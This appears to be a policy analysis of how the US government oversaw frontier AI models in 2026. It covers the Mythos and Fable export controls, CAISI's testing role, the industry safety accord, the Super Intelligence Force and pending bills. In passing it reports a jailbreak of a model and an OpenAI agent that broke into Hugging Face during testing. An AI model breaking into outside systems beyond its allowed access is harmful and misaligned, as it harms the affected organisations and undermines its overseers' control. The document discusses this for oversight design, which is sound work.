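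To judge the danger, officials had to find out whether the jailbreak worked and whether it gave attackers anything they could not get from other public models. Amazon's report was evidence only that it worked. To answer the second question, someone had to try the same attack on rival companies' models. CAISI was well placed to do this because it had agreements with all five major American developers.

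CAISI seems to have tested the model in the days before it went offline, and its new head, Chris Fall, received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. It cited a Politico report naming seven officials in the first discussions, including Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls. Fall was not among the seven, but he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

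The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but several people close to the president fought over what it should be. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Others, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, also tried to influence the decision.

On 26 June Lutnick let a listed group of trusted American companies and agencies use Mythos. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic had promised to look harder for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious use. The department kept the right to restore the controls.

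The government had thus approved a model within a month of an order that created no approval system. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to this becoming the long-term default.

Reddie and Hoefer criticised the use of export controls, which Congress designed mainly for transfers of particular goods, software or information. A customer abroad who asks a model a question does not receive the model itself, so it is unclear what the company has exported. Hoefer warned that a series of such decisions could become a set of rules that nobody had debated in public. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

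### Fewer public findings

CAISI's public assessments stopped in the same month. The halt either had exceptions or had ended by July, when CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI appeared. During the halt, outsiders could not tell whether CAISI had confirmed Amazon's finding or tried the same attack on other companies' models.

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary testing framework. The White House finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn from them. But the White House could have published the procedure without revealing anything about attacks. Companies would then know who decides, how long a review takes and how to challenge a mistake, and outsiders could check whether officials treat favoured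 and unpopular companies alike.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the accord. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports.

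The accord and CAISSI's model-testing agreements are both voluntary, and they cover different sets of companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers with testing agreements in May.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the force, which reports to Trump and Wiles. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

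Under its charter, the force must also review how the government receives reports of hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements that need no new legal powers. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that industry would remain the main manager of risk. The force could continue beyond 120 days or hand its functions to an agency.

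Clayton has more standing than most coordinators because he already coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models are covered. Bessent, Wiles and the defence secretary are among the force's members, so the people who disagreed in June now have somewhere to settle their differences. But Trump also told the force to keep the United States in the lead, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". A coordinator charged with keeping that lead may be too quick to dismiss a warning that would delay an American model.

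On 3 December the force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord. By 31 December each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the controls should keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

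These dates make the promises easier to check, but no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company will also choose its own auditor, although Stein and colleagues wanted a public body to carry out or assign critical audits. CAISI could partly make up for this by repeating some of the auditors' tests.

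### Moving the testers to the White House

The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI.

The events of June support this explanation. The officials who had the president's attention decided what happened to Mythos and Fable, while the people who had tested the model had little say. A tester working alongside Cairncross could correct a technical mistake before it became an order. Britain has a similar arrangement. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI.

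The move could also make the centre less independent. The same White House had removed the centre's director in April, and the administration had stopped the centre's reports in June. Officials who work for the president's advisers may hesitate to contradict them, and a technical finding may be treated as one more opinion in a private discussion. The testers who stay at NIST would also lose three of their senior colleagues.

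The officials might both gain influence over decisions and lose the freedom to criticise them. They would keep more of that freedom if the centre could publish its results without White House approval, and if its staff had the protection against dismissal that Katyal recommended for dissenting officials. Leung's double role has not stopped UK AISI from publishing unwelcome findings.

### CAISSI and UK AISI

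Congress gave the American centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The centre also has a $10 million government loan to spend over two years, so it has about $15 million for the year. UK AISI has almost six times as much, probably close to $90 million, and more than three times the staff.

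| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, and open to interference by the American government |
| Links to government leaders | Two White House officials help to manage it | One of its leaders advises the prime minister |
| Publication | Halted by the administration in June | Continued through 2026 |

British testers are also better connected to other agencies. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, contributes to the work of regulators and appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, as its interim director. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack, which had taken the institute five months to build. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed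 just over five hours.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can stop a release, so legal power does not explain why UK AISI has more influence. Money, stable leadership and the support of ministers probably matter more. Britain also has less at stake, because an unwelcome finding from UK AISI usually concerns an American company, while CAISI's findings can hurt companies that the president wants to help.

Money alone would not close the gap quickly. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the government struggles to recruit specialists who could easily earn more in industry. He wanted to attract them for temporary tours of duty. Such tours would bring in recent knowledge of how the laboratories work, but people who expect to return to a developer may be reluctant to offend it.

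### Which troubles came from overlap?

Overlap contributed most to the confusion over who would decide, the same problem the 9/11 Commission raised when it asked who the quarterback was. In 18 days the government banned Mythos and Fable for foreigners, allowed Mythos for selected users and then lifted both restrictions, while senior officials argued over the terms. Anthropic had to satisfy the Commerce Department without knowing which other official might object.

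However, the people whose roles overlapped were mostly policymakers. As far as the public record shows, only one federal body tested Fable before the ban, and it was small and had little influence. The government had several people competing to make the decision and only one weak source of technical evidence. Advocates of overlap recommend almost the opposite, with several independent testers and a clear rule for acting on what they find.

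| Trouble in 2026 | Main cause | Would one merged body have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials fought over the response to Fable | Overlapping claims to decide | Probably, if the president had respected its authority |
| CAISI's tests had little effect | No authority | Only if the law required officials to consider them |
| The White House removed the director and the administration stopped reports | No independence | No, and one order could have silenced every federal tester |
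| The centre could afford few specialists | Too little money | Partly, by pooling staff |
| The June order covered only cyber capabilities | A narrow mandate | No, unless the mandate also changed |
| Anthropic did not know what to fix | No fair procedure | Not by itself |

Nothing suggests that CAISI, the NSA or CISA worked less hard because the others were involved. The public record doesn't show whether their tests share blind spots, because the NSA's test is secret and CAISI's results on Fable are unpublished. There was more evidence of capture by a political patron, in the broad sense that an overseer loses the freedom to contradict the president. As Katyal's reasoning would predict, spreading the work over several departments gave little protection against this, because they all answer to the president.

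Companies and officials shared information when they wanted to. Amazon's report reached the top of the government within days, and by December developers had told both the NSA and CAISSI about weaknesses in cryptography. Information moved less well from the government to Anthropic and the public. The shortage of experts was a bigger workload problem than repeated reporting, because the federal schemes were voluntary and the June order added tasks but no money.

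Nobody has published enough to show whether Amazon exaggerated the danger, so the episode cannot count as either a successful warning or a false alarm. The ban might have been a reasonable precaution while officials checked, even if Amazon exaggerated, and lifting it after 18 days might have been a mistake if Amazon was right. The effects of the oversight structure are also hard to separate from those of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Another president with the same agencies might have consulted CAISI first and published its findings, and an administration with a single powerful regulator might have used it against a company it disliked.

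### The bills before Congress

The most modest proposal, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million, roughly what UK AISI seems to have. He withdrew an amendment for that sum because nobody yet knew what the centre's work would cost, and a House rule was also an obstacle to authorising more than $20 million.

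A future administration would find it harder to abolish a centre that had its own statute, but the statute would not require anyone to follow the centre's advice.

The Act also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Some legislators have discussed the Energy, Defense and State departments instead. They worry that the Commerce Department's purpose of promoting economic growth can conflict with delaying a dangerous model.

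The Energy Department has national security experts and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Its specialists were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes. Moving AI reviews there could improve the tests, especially for nuclear dangers. But the energy secretary answers to the same president, and the testers might lose time and staff in the move.

Larger proposals would use private verification organisations. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for the centre, move it out of NIST and have it license these organisations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain one, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but would not have to follow its recommendations. For three years, the draft would also override state laws on developing models. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* interprets this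 as a way to avoid fragmentation.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. It would cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and create a public register of large developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that GAO would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the industry. These reports would help expose lenient auditors, although developers might still be able to choose the most lenient one until GAO noticed.

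In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan House draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The next table adds a bill and a framework that would give power to other bodies.

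| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Who would test | Power over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator in Commerce | Private organisations | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Private organisations | Every advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in Commerce | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary could block a release |
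| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | No new testers | Department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
| National AI Charter Act, a framework | New charter authority | Government testing facilities | High-risk systems would need approval before release |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to link testing to regulatory authority. Its evaluators would examine models before companies used them internally, so a developer could not avoid a test by delaying public release. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. But evaluators who spent years inside one company might come to share its assumptions, and the bill relies on a single government tester. MONITOR's private organisations could provide a second opinion if the regulator chose them and had some models tested twice.

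The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a bill can fail to cover the event that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

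If Congress passed both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, developers would report some incidents to Commerce within 72 hours and to Homeland Security within 15 days. Either department could stop a system, so together they would probably miss fewer dangers than one department would, but also stop more safe systems. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to consult Commerce before stopping a system, which might prevent some mistakes without giving Commerce a veto.

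Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter proposal comes closest to full consolidation. One authority would oversee compliance and manage federal testing, though Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more. Company fees would fund the authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The Office of Thrift Supervision also depended on fees, but banks could leave it for another regulator. AI companies would have no other regulator to move to, so this authority would have less reason to please them.

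Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They will still lack the 60 senators usually needed to end debate and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming House committee leaders are already lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Even if Trump signed the SAFE AI Act in January, most of its rules would not take effect until July 2028, although the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.
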